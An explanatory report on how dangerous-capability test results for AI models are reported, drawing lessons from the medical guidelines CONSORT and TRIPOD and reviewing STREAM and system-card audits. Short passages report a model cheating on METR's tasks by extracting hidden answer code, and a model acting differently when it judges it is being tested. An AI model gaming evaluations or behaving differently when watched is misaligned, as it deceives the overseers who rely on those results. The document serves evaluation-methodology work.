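# Minimum reporting checklists for dangerous-capability test results, and what CONSORT and TRIPOD teach about them

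## Why scores on the same dangerous-capability test can fail to compare

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as giving expert help with a pathogen or carrying out a cyberattack. Several leading AI companies run such tests on their new models and publish the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually a percentage. The comparisons readers naturally make between companies' percentages are often unreliable, because the companies ran the test in different ways and did not fully explain how. One proposed remedy is a minimum reporting checklist, a short list of facts that every published result would have to state.

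The companies themselves rely on the scores. In September 2026 OpenAI found that its new model GPT-6 Astra exceeded the company's thresholds on three of four biology tests. As a precaution, it treated the model as able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, a rating that requires stronger safeguards. Outsiders use the scores too. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, that governments need well-documented results to avoid both too much caution and too little, and that other groups need them to prepare for capabilities that have not yet arrived. Nearly all of these uses involve comparing a model's score with that of a rival's model, last year's model or a human expert.

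### One test, two formats

An episode from the spring of 2025 shows how a comparison can go wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, had built the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory work with viruses, especially troubleshooting experiments. On 16 April, OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3, then its newest reasoning model, with results on 350 of SecureBio's questions in a single-answer format, where the model picks one option. Every model in the comparison, even the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%.

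On a virology troubleshooting test, o3 scored higher than the older o1 in one format but tied with it in an easier one, and the tie alone would have suggested no improvement. After the tie, SecureBio published the test and recommended the harder format, in which each question comes with four to ten statements and the model must select every true one and no false one. When SecureBio ran both models this way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the two pairs of scores in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and suggested that the tie might reflect saturation, meaning that the easier format had no room left to show a difference.

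Some arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a question has six statements and a model judges each one correctly 84% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all six right about 35% of the time (0.84⁶). If its accuracy per statement rises to 87%, it gets all six right about 43% of the time (0.87⁶), so a three-point gain in accuracy adds about eight points to the score. Judgements about one experiment are surely not independent, so these figures are not estimates for o1 and o3. Still, the all-or-nothing rule enlarges small differences in this range, while in a single-answer format a model can often pick the best option without being sure about the rest.

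The format may not explain the whole nine-point gap. OpenAI used an early variant of the test with a slightly different set of questions, as Reed and colleagues mention in a footnote, and different teams ran the two pairs of tests. The human scores also differed. In the multiple-response format, 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%. A reader who took o3's 59% from the system card and the 22.1% from SecureBio's paper would conclude that o3 was 2.7 times as accurate as the experts. In the matching pairs, o3 scored 59% against a human score of 40%, or about one and a half times as high, and 44% against 22%, or twice as high.

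OpenAI disclosed the single-answer format in the o3 report, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format. But readers in April 2025 had no indication that the format mattered.

OpenAI has since switched to SecureBio's preferred scoring. Its 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models reported 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of them, and 53.5% for SecureBio's own best run, which is about as close as two separate testers can expect to get. But OpenAI's question counts still differ between models. It lists 350 questions for GPT-5.6 and 322 for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 55.78%. SecureBio gives the size of the test as 322. Readers would need to know whether the two models answered the same questions before drawing any conclusion from Astra's lead of about a quarter of a point.

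### What goes into a score

The problem also arises outside virology. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, warns that differences in set-up and in access to the model make it "hard to compare any two scores on the same benchmark". A score depends on both the model and a series of identifiable choices the tester makes.

The task subset is the part of a benchmark that the testers ran and counted. CVE-Bench has 40 challenges in attacking web applications, but OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 on only 34 because it had trouble moving the rest onto its own systems. A model that solves 17 of those 34 scores 50%, but its score on all 40 could be from 42.5% to 57.5%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's results on the virology test without its image questions and warns that these results do not represent the complete test.

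A test's scoring rule has to specify how to count a model's refusals to answer. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 questions on the unwritten know-how of biological work. Astra scored 63.33% when refusals counted as wrong and 90.00% when they counted as right, which gives an upper bound on what it might know. OpenAI's threshold is 80%, so the treatment of refusals alone determines whether Astra falls above or below it.

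Refusals depend on the model variant, meaning the exact version tested, including its stage of training and active safeguards. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" or "railfree" variant that has not learned to refuse. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the railfree variant set a new high score on a task about getting past the screening of DNA orders, while the version meant for launch, also called GPT-5.6 Sol, refused the task.

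Two pieces of software, the harness and the scaffold, connect the test to the model. The harness presents the tasks, runs the model, and records and scores the outcome. The scaffold consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control loop that let the model work on a task in many steps. People use the two words loosely, and one program may do both jobs.

Scores also depend on how many times the model tried each task and how the testers combined the tries into one score. OpenAI reported success within 12 attempts for o3's hacking challenges, but for GPT-5.6 on CVE-Bench it reported the success rate of a single attempt, measured over three. A model that solves every task one time in ten scores 10% on single attempts and about 72% if one success in twelve is enough.

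Each attempt also has a budget, which is a limit on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), time, steps, money or reasoning effort. In 2025, SecureBio saw by accident how the budget can affect scores while testing ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and runs code. According to OpenAI, the product seemed to change partway through testing and began answering after one reasoning step of about 15 seconds, whereas before it had worked through long chains of actions. Its scores on the questions being tested at that point fell below o3's.

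Elicitation is everything testers do to bring out a model's best performance, including the scaffold, the attempts and the budget. The baseline is a comparison score, usually from human experts or novices, that helps readers interpret the model's score.

### Complete, reproducible, comparable, good

It is easy to slide from "this report has all the details" to "this result is sound". Four different properties are in play.

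Completeness is the share of required items that a report states. In the CVE-Bench entry for GPT-5.6, OpenAI states the benchmark version, the number of challenges run, the type of prompt, the number of attempts, and that the model could not see the applications' source code. The entry is complete if a checklist requires only those five items, but it might not be if the checklist is longer. A completeness figure therefore means little without the checklist used to calculate it.

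A result is reproducible if another team could run the same test and get the same outcome. OpenAI describes its 60 know-how questions in some detail but has never published them, so no outsider can repeat the test. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a highly detailed report may not allow replication when the model variant, the scaffold or the test is private.

Two results are comparable when the difference between them can be attributed to the models rather than to how they were tested. A report can be complete and its results still not be comparable with earlier ones. For example, when OpenAI published the ChatGPT agent card in July 2025, it had replaced the hacking challenges from the o3 report with a harder set. OpenAI explained the change, warned that the scores were "not directly comparable to previous system cards", and estimated that models did roughly 30–50% worse on the new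 set. Readers can see why the old and new scores differ but can't convert one into the other, because the uncertainty in that estimate would exceed most gaps between models. To make a valid comparison possible, OpenAI had to run o3 and o4-mini, an earlier and smaller model, again on the new set.

Whether the test measures the dangerous ability people care about is a separate question. The virology test leaves out overtly hazardous material, so a high score shows relevant knowledge but not that a model could guide someone through an attack from start to finish.

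A test result can be well reported and still be a poor measurement, as a result from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, shows. METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard scaffold, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded the cheating attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR published all three figures and explained why they differ, but it considers none of them robust, and it is hard to think of a reporting item that would have fixed that.

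### A rule for what belongs on the list

Almost any change of set-up moves a score a little, so a list of everything that affects scores would be endless. A minimum list should include an item only if changing that item alone could reverse the order of two models. That is, some model A must score higher than some model B under one set-up, and lower than B under another set-up that differs only in that item.

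The way refusals are scored can change which model ranks first, even when the answers are the same. *BioSecBench-Function* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 combinations of model and scaffold on 111 tasks in interpreting biological data. With refusals left out of the count, Anthropic's Opus 5 led with 50.3%, ahead of xAI's Grok 4.6 with 44.1%. With refusals counted as failures, Opus 5 dropped to 42.3%, while Grok 4.6, which almost never refused, stayed at 44.1% and took the lead.

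Changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of another pair of models. GPT-5.5 beat the newer GPT-5.6 Sol by 37% to 32% under OpenAI's Codex, but lost by 29% to 38% under a scaffold called PI. (Wang and colleagues call these scaffolds "harnesses", meaning the programs that give the model its tools and prompts.) The ranking still reverses if refusals count as failures, with GPT-5.5 ahead by 25% to 21% under Codex and behind by 20% to 25% under PI. With only 111 tasks, chance could account for some of these gaps. The refusal example is clearer evidence because it involves no new runs.

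By this standard, the o1 and o3 episode is weaker evidence than it first looks, because a tie became a gap rather than a reversal, and the question set changed along with the format. It is still the better illustration of how readers go wrong. The rule also extends fairly naturally to thresholds. If the expert baseline of 80% replaces the second model, Astra's scores of 63.33% and 90.00% are also a reversal, since one is below the baseline and the other is above it.

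The rule also excludes some items. For example, McCaslin and colleagues would have developers predict how their near-future models will perform. Those predictions may be useful to governments, but they cannot change which of two tested models scored higher.

### The argument for making it mandatory

The case for a short, compulsory list has four premises:

1. Missing details stop readers from comparing published results.
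2. A checklist gets developers to report those details.
3. Once developers report the details, readers can compare the results.
4. Someone can bind developers to the list.

If all four hold, a mandatory list would make dangerous-capability results comparable, and testers would have to do little more than write down what they already know. If any one fails, the list may still help, but less.

The premise that missing details prevent comparison is close to obvious, although in the virology case the reader had the key detail and lacked the knowledge to use it. The weakest premise seems to be that reporting the details makes results comparable. Reporting scores under both treatments of refusals does let a reader compare two models, but when a report discloses a new set of hacking challenges, the reader learns only that the scores can't be compared. AI has only a short record on whether a checklist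 changes what people report and whether anyone can make them follow it. Medicine has a much longer one, from CONSORT, its reporting guideline for clinical trials, and TRIPOD, its counterpart for prediction models.

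## What CONSORT and TRIPOD require of medical reports

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) lists the facts that every report of a randomised trial should contain. In such a trial, researchers assign patients to different treatments by chance and compare how the groups fare. TRIPOD does the same for studies of prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. Both guidelines set a minimum for what a report must state, but do not prescribe how to do the study.

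### Trial reports before CONSORT

By the mid-1990s medical journals had been publishing randomised trials for almost 50 years, yet readers often still could not tell how researchers had run them. In *Better reporting of randomised controlled trials*, the statistician Douglas Altman (1996) complained that authors used the word "randomised" in place of describing their procedures. Some of those procedures could be inferior methods such as alternation, where every other patient gets the new treatment and the doctor who enrols patients therefore knows which treatment comes next. A doctor who believes in the new drug can delay enrolling a frail patient by one turn so that the patient doesn't receive it, which makes the drug look better than it is. A sound trial needs an unpredictable sequence of treatments and allocation concealment, which means hiding that sequence from the people who enrol patients.

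Most trial reports did not describe randomisation adequately. Moher, Schulz and Altman (2001), in *The CONSORT statement*, cite a check of 71 trials published in three journals in 1994, in which 61% did not make clear whether anyone had concealed the allocation sequence. In a review of 122 trials of a common class of antidepressants, only one paper described its randomisation adequately. Moher, Hopewell and colleagues (2010) explain in *CONSORT 2010 Explanation and Elaboration* that these gaps matter because trials with inadequate methods tend to exaggerate the effect of a treatment. They add that 5% of 206 reports of supposedly randomised trials in obstetrics and gynaecology described studies that were not truly randomised. The real share was probably higher, since most reports gave too little detail to check.

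In 1994 two groups independently published lists of what a trial report should contain. Drummond Rennie urged them in the journal JAMA to combine their efforts, and Begg, Cho and colleagues (1996) published the result, a 21-item checklist and a flow chart, as *Improving the quality of reporting of randomized controlled trials*. The BMJ, JAMA and the Lancet adopted it at once. From January 1997 the BMJ required authors to submit a completed checklist giving the page number for each item.

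By 2001, the CONSORT group's stated rule was to include an item if evidence linked its omission to biased results, or if readers needed it to judge whether a trial was reliable or relevant. Ethics approval, funding and the trial's registration number did not qualify, although the group called them highly desirable. The group added funding and registration in 2010. The checklist has grown at every revision, from 21 items to 22 in 2001, 25 in 2010 and 30 in 2025, which suggests that an AI checklist may be hard to keep short.

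### How the 2025 version came about

The latest revision began in January 2020, when the CONSORT group joined with the group behind SPIRIT, a guideline for trial protocols (the plans researchers write before a trial starts). Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. The team searched the literature for comments on the 2010 version and built a database of evidence about reporting and bias in trials. It also collected recommendations from the researchers who led the writing of several CONSORT extensions, which are supplements for particular kinds of trial or result. It then used this material to draw up a list of possible changes.

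The team then put the list through a Delphi survey, a method in which the same people rate proposals over several rounds. The three rounds drew 317, 303 and 290 people, who rated each item on a five-point scale. Of the participants, 198 were statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists, 47 were journal editors and 17 were patient representatives, with some people in more than one group. In March 2023, 30 invited experts discussed the results online for two days. When the experts disagreed, the organisers held an anonymous poll, but the polls were advisory and no fixed level of support counted as consensus. A smaller executive group settled the wording in Oxford the following month. Five journals published the guideline in April 2025.

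The core of the guideline is its checklist, and the item on outcomes shows how exact it is. Authors who measured blood pressure must state the variable (systolic pressure, for instance), the metric (the final value or the change from the start), how they combined patients' results (as a median or a proportion) and when they took the measurement. They must also have chosen all of this in advance.

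The checklist comes with a diagram that tracks participants through enrolment, assignment to a group, follow-up and analysis. Authors fill in the numbers at each stage and give reasons for losses and exclusions. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* points out that people who leave a trial after assignment are unlikely to be typical of everyone in it. If 100 people start on a drug, 30 stop because it makes them ill and the authors analyse only the other 70, the drug will look better than it is. The 1996 diagram lacked some of these numbers, and after a critic pointed this out, the 2001 version added the number of people in the main analysis.

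The third part is a long companion document, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), which gives the reason for each item and usually a published example of good reporting. It explains even the item on identifying the study as a randomised trial. If a paper doesn't use the word "randomised", indexers may not classify it as a trial, and people searching for trials may miss it.

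The 2025 revision added seven items, rewrote three and dropped one. The dropped item, on how far the findings generalise, became part of the item on limitations. A new open-science section covers registration, access to the protocol and statistical analysis plan, data sharing, funding and conflicts of interest. Other additions cover patient involvement, how researchers looked for harms and handled missing data, who is included in each analysis, and what treatment patients actually received. Authors must now also report any outcome or analysis they did not specify in advance. Hopewell and colleagues warn that CONSORT is not a tool for assessing quality, and a bad trial can satisfy every item.

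### TRIPOD and its two successors

Reports on prediction models had similar problems. A typical model uses facts such as a patient's age and blood pressure to estimate, for example, the chance of a heart attack within ten years. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (Collins, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) cites reviews of 47 reports on cancer models, 39 on diabetes models and 71 prediction studies in leading general journals. All three reviews found poor reporting. In the diabetes papers, for example, authors often described poorly which predictors they had examined and how they had handled missing data.

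To make TRIPOD, a steering committee found 129 possible items in the literature and merged them into 76. It surveyed 27 people, 24 of whom answered, and then reviewed every item at a three-day meeting in Oxford in June 2011. The published guideline has 22 items, or 37 counting subitems separately. One item, which has no equivalent in CONSORT, requires authors to present the full model, including every coefficient, so that other people can calculate the risk for a new patient.

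Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) replaced this list with the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which also covers machine learning and has 27 items and 52 subitems. They started with 65 candidate items and ran two survey rounds, with 170 and 200 respondents. After the first round, they dropped, merged or reworded items that fewer than 70% of respondents supported. An item on patient involvement got 69% support in the second round, but the steering group kept it for discussion at the final 28-person meeting, and it made the list. The new version also puts more weight on fairness between groups of patients and on open science. Since a machine-learning model may have no formula short enough to print, authors can meet the specification item by providing code or an interface to the model, as long as they state any restrictions on access.

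The project took five years from its announcement in April 2019. Large language models arrived before it ended, but the guideline's developers had not considered them. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, which covers radiology research, explains why that matters. A language model can give different answers to the same input, and its training data contains so much public text that it may include the test material.

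Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tried to fill the gap with *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. They worked much faster, with a single survey round in spring 2024 that drew 26 responses from 56 invitations. The consensus meeting began the day before the survey closed, and the paper appeared in January 2025. It describes the checklist as having 19 main items and 50 subitems, but one of its diagrams starts from 59 and the printed table has 49 separate entries.

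Authors have to state the model's name, version and last training date, how they developed the prompts, the settings they used to generate text, and the computing power the work required. The checklist is modular, so the required entries depend on the type of study and task. For a study that evaluates an existing model on multiple-choice questions, the checklist's codes still mark 42 of the 49 entries as applicable, though several of those concern patient records and would not be relevant to a virology quiz.

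### Medical items and their AI counterparts

Many of the medical items translate readily into the terms of a dangerous-capability evaluation.

| Medical item | What authors must state | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Participant flow (CONSORT) | Numbers assigned, treated and analysed, with reasons for losses | Tasks in the benchmark, run, excluded, refused and counted, with reasons |
| Description of the intervention (CONSORT) | The treatment, in enough detail to repeat it | The scaffold: prompts, tools, memory and control loop |
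| Intervention as delivered (CONSORT) | What patients actually received | What happened in the run, such as crashes or a change to the product midway |
| Prespecified outcomes (CONSORT) | Variable, metric, method of combining results and time point | The scoring rule, including the treatment of refusals and repeated attempts |
| Full model specification (TRIPOD, TRIPOD+AI) | Formula, code or access that lets others use the model | The model variant: exact version, stage of training and active safeguards |
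| Generation settings (TRIPOD-LLM) | Randomness, maximum length and similar settings | Part of the budget for each attempt |
| Comparison with people or other models (TRIPOD-LLM) | How the authors made the comparison | The baseline |

Participant flow may be the most useful of these to borrow. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on OpenAI's 60 know-how questions, 63.33% and 90.00%, differ only in how refusals count. If each question counted once, the model got 38 right, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. A flow diagram would show those three numbers, and readers could work out that the model was right on 38 of the 44 questions it answered, or about 86%.

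Model specification and model variant match less closely. TRIPOD requires the specification so that other people can run the model on new patients. Even an exact variant name only identifies the model the developer tested, and readers can't use the model with the name alone. Publishing a dangerous model in full would meet the TRIPOD standard, but it would defeat the purpose of the test.

### Which guideline is closer

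TRIPOD is a closer precedent than CONSORT for most of a dangerous-capability checklist, because the prediction-model studies it covers resemble capability tests. In both, researchers give a model cases with known answers and report how well it did, and readers compare that figure with figures from other studies. TRIPOD-LLM already covers prompts, versions and generation settings, so people writing an AI checklist would not have to invent those items.

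TRIPOD-LLM has gaps where dangerous-capability tests most need detail. No entry explicitly covers tools and control loops, the number of attempts per task, refusals or active safeguards. Authors have to describe the flow of data only if they use patient records, and to state whether they had a protocol or registered the study only if they tested the model in a healthcare setting. Someone who runs a benchmark on an existing model can therefore skip both. CONSORT is stronger on both. A sensible AI checklist would take most of its items from TRIPOD-LLM, and participant flow and prespecified outcomes from CONSORT.

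CONSORT is the better guide throughout for one kind of test, in which a developer randomly assigns novices to attempt laboratory tasks with or without a model's help. Such a test is a randomised trial, so CONSORT applies with little change.

### Where the analogy strains

Most dangerous-capability tests involve no randomisation, which limits what CONSORT can teach about reporting them. A randomised trial contains its own comparison. Both groups attend the same clinics and are measured in the same way, so a difference larger than chance would produce is probably due to the treatment. CONSORT helps readers judge whether that comparison was sound. Its founders also wanted to help reviewers who combine several trials, but a single well-reported trial is already informative. A model's benchmark score has no second group, so readers have to find a comparison in another report, from a developer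 who may have done everything differently. The closest AI equivalent of a trial's two groups is to test the models being compared under one set-up, which requires a change to the test rather than to its reporting.

The evidence behind CONSORT's items doesn't transfer to AI tests either, because much of it concerns how trials exaggerate treatment effects when researchers assign patients to groups badly. An AI checklist would need its own evidence about which omissions mislead readers. The reversals in model rankings described earlier provide some, but not enough.

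Developers can also repeat a test easily, whereas a trial may take years and nobody runs it ten times to choose the best result. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right on each run. Its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of five points. Over ten runs, the best score will average about 58% and the worst about 42%. The spread will be smaller if the model tends to get the same questions right each time. A developer who reports one run without mentioning the other nine can therefore choose from a range of about 16 points. Prespecified outcomes are therefore more important for AI than for medicine, and the checklist would also need to include the number of complete runs. However, omissions are easier to repair in AI testing. If a trial report from 1994 doesn't explain how patients were assigned, the information may be gone for good, but a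 developer who still has the model can run the test again.

AI products change constantly, sometimes in the middle of a test, as SecureBio found with ChatGPT agent, whereas a drug is usually the same substance from one trial to the next. TRIPOD-LLM addresses part of this problem by requiring authors to give the date on which they ran a closed model. Gallifant and colleagues also want them to record whether the model stayed frozen while they collected data.

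Reporting guidelines have trouble keeping up with AI development. CONSORT 2025 took more than five years, and OpenAI went from o3 to GPT-6 Astra in less than a third of that time. TRIPOD-LLM keeps its items current through a panel that meets every three months to revise them. But two reports published a year apart could then follow different versions, and the older one may lack details that a reader needs to compare them. An AI checklist would probably need a small core that rarely changes, with newer items kept separate.

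The hardest difference is in incentives. The sponsor of a drug trial usually gains from a large effect, and much of CONSORT guards against exaggeration. (Drug companies still supported it. Abbott, GlaxoWellcome, Merck and TAP helped pay for the group's meetings, according to *The CONSORT statement*.) A developer may gain from a low score on a dangerous-capability test, because a high one can mean costly safeguards or a delayed release. The developer can easily get a low score without falsifying anything, by using a weak scaffold, a small budget or a model variant that refuses most questions.

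Side-effect reporting in medicine is a closer parallel, since a sponsor also gains from a low number. Trials usually record fewer side effects when investigators wait for patients to complain than when they ask every patient at every visit. The new CONSORT item on harms therefore requires authors to state how they defined harms and whether they looked for them systematically. The equivalent for a dangerous-capability test is a statement of how hard the developer tried to bring out the capability.

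Even so, readers of AI results are worse off than readers of drug trials, who at least know which result the sponsor wants. An AI developer may want a low score, but sometimes it wants a high one, for instance to sell a model's skill at finding security flaws. The same company may have reasons to push a cyber score up and a biology score down, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot correct for either.

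## Existing checklists for AI evaluation reports and what audits found

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed AI evaluation practices or reporting standards, and extracted 730 recommendations. No developer could follow all of them on every test, so a useful checklist includes only some of them.

### STREAM

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is the closest equivalent to CONSORT for dangerous-capability tests. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They call it version 1 and expect to revise it. It includes worked examples of good reporting and a three-page template for developers to fill in. Like CONSORT, it covers how developers report a test, not the quality of the test itself.

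STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test bears on, the results that would rule it in or out, and an example question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the techniques for bringing out the model's ability |
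| Model performance | 3 | Summary statistics, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human comparison group were and how they did, or why there was no such group and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, predictions, the time allowed for interpretation, and any disagreements |

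Some criteria are alternatives. Three apply if people graded the answers and three others if a model did, and the baseline criteria are also split into two alternative sets, so usually at most 23 criteria apply to a single test.

Each criterion has "minimum" elements and "full credit" elements. A model report partially satisfies the criterion if it contains all the minimum elements, and satisfies it if it also contains all or most of the full-credit elements.

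STREAM counts only what is in the model report itself, so a developer who runs a published benchmark must repeat details such as the number of questions and the experts' scores from the benchmark's own paper. This is convenient for readers, but a low STREAM score doesn't prove secrecy, since some of the missing facts may be public elsewhere. As an exception, a developer may withhold sensitive details if an independent party has seen them and says so in the report.

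Version 1 of STREAM applies only to benchmarks on chemical and biological dangers. McCaslin and colleagues started there because benchmarks are common in model reports, and because there seems to be more agreement on which capabilities would be alarming in chemistry and biology than in most other areas. The standard doesn't cover hacking tests, trials with human novices or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). McCaslin and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to extend it to cybersecurity, but that may be optimistic. Scores on hacking tests depend heavily on the scaffold and the budget, and STREAM's summary checklist has no separate line for either. Both fall under one broad criterion, that elicitation techniques be described "in sufficient detail".

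STREAM is meant to let outsiders judge how rigorous a company's tests were and whether its conclusions follow, rather than to make scores comparable. That is why it has eight criteria on threat relevance and interpretation. Most of them would fail the test proposed earlier for a minimum list, under which an item belongs only if changing it could reverse the order of two models. They may still be worth including for other reasons.

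### The audit of three model reports

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in spring 2025. They scored each chemical and biological benchmark individually. For most benchmarks, two analysts worked separately and recorded their reasons, but for Gemini a single analyst made the first assessment. All three auditors then met to settle differences, and voted in the few cases where they could not agree. They sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores.

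| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, on biology research (the report's highest count) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test, and a test on knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction (the report's highest count) | 5 of 19 (26%) |
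| Best of all three | The best-reported test for each criterion | 16 of 23 (70%) |

The last row describes an imaginary report that copies the best available entry for every criterion. It satisfies eight criteria fully and eight partially. If a satisfied criterion counts 1, a partially satisfied one 0.5 and an unmet one 0, it earns 12 points out of 23. The companies could therefore have improved a good deal just by copying one another, but they would still have fallen far short of full marks.

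All three companies ran some version of the virology test, but they reported the results inconsistently. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. No single report let readers both compare the model with experts and judge how much of the difference might be due to chance.

No report met even the minimum for the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of them:

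- **Example questions.** Claude Opus 4's report included a private 33-question test on biological weapons, with so little description that readers could not tell whether it tested simple recall or the ability to plan. The auditors suggest that companies may fear revealing something dangerous, or leaking test material into the training data of later models. They recommend publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI had done in 2024.
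- **Full details of elicitation.** Many reports gave some basic information, but not enough for a reader to judge whether a different scaffold or a larger budget would have raised the score. Companies may want to keep these details from attackers or from competitors.
- **Conditions that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI had thresholds that it used internally. Neither explained what combination of results would have led it to a different judgement about the model's risk.

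The gap in elicitation is the most serious one for comparing scores, because that criterion covers the prompts, scaffold and budget, which are among the choices most likely to change which of two models scores higher. A report could meet most of STREAM's other criteria and still leave readers unable to compare its scores with those in other reports.

Adding a missing human baseline can also create a false comparison. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Gemini's results to show what readers had been missing. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But Gemini took the virology test in the single-answer format, while the experts' score came from the harder format with several correct answers, which Reed and colleagues acknowledge in a caption. The added baseline therefore makes Gemini look better on that test than a fair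 comparison would.

The audit covers only three reports, all from companies that were among the most open, so the industry's average score was probably lower. All three auditors had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could score some criteria differently. The most important limit is that all three model reports came out before STREAM did, so the audit measures how developers reported without the checklist and cannot show whether the checklist changes reporting.

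### Model reports in 2026

Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. OpenAI's 2026 entries on CVE-Bench and on biological know-how, described earlier, support that impression.

Anthropic's recent reports clearly identify model variants and give reasons for their conclusions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that these are the same model with different safeguards, and that Anthropic based its overall risk assessment on Mythos, the more permissive one. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

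Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives as a reason the model's lack of improvement on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. This comes close to meeting STREAM's criterion that a report state what would have changed the conclusion, because it implies that a model without those weaknesses might get a different rating. It is still weaker than a condition that the company sets and publishes before the test.

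These are selected examples, so they are weak evidence of how complete the reports are overall. Longer reports also aren't always clearer. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from one set of automated audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection concerns tests of behaviour rather than capability, but a model that recognises a capability test could also perform differently on it, and none of STREAM's 28 criteria covers this.

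### What public institutes ask for

Government bodies have written broader guidance. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, which sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, whether or not they test dangerous capabilities. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, describes practices for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked for comments on the relative importance of the practices, so it had not yet settled which ones would belong on a minimum list.

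Comments on the draft closed on 31 March. Other institutes were still citing the draft in July, and NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December 2026, although the list may be incomplete. Studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task need separate guidance. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft of this guidance, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.

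A group of public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union went into more detail in July 2026. *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. They should document:

- the model version and the company whose servers ran it, since two providers may serve the same model with different capabilities
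- the settings that control randomness, and the reasoning effort
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them
- the number of tries at each question, and how they were combined into a score
- the exact version of the test code

Evaluators should also give a measure of uncertainty and report any signs that the model had detected it was being tested. But much of this advice is about what records to keep, so an evaluator could follow a good part of it and publish very little.

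UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) expects such shared practices to make evaluations easier to compare. Under the guidance, evaluators should grade every model's answers in the same way, but may vary the prompts and settings if they want to find the best each model can do. Identical prompts can also mislead, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. Two evaluators who follow the guidance with different goals may therefore still produce scores that readers shouldn't compare.

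Some of the advice even creates new differences. The guidance tells evaluators who adjust prompts to improve a model's performance to do so on one part of the benchmark and report the score on another, so that they don't tune the prompts to the questions used for the final score. It suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for that score as a starting point. On a test the size of SecureBio's virology test, which has 322 questions, that leaves between 64 and 97. A score of 55% on 80 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, compared with about 5 points on all 322. The precaution is sensible, but a reader who doesn't know about it will mistake a score on a quarter of the test for a score on the whole test.

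The guidance's largest omission is agent tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps. It leaves these mostly to other documents, although it says many of its practices also apply to them. This omission affects most hacking tests. The guidance also excludes interpreting results, studying human uplift and building new tests. UK AISI says the network will pay particular attention to agents next.

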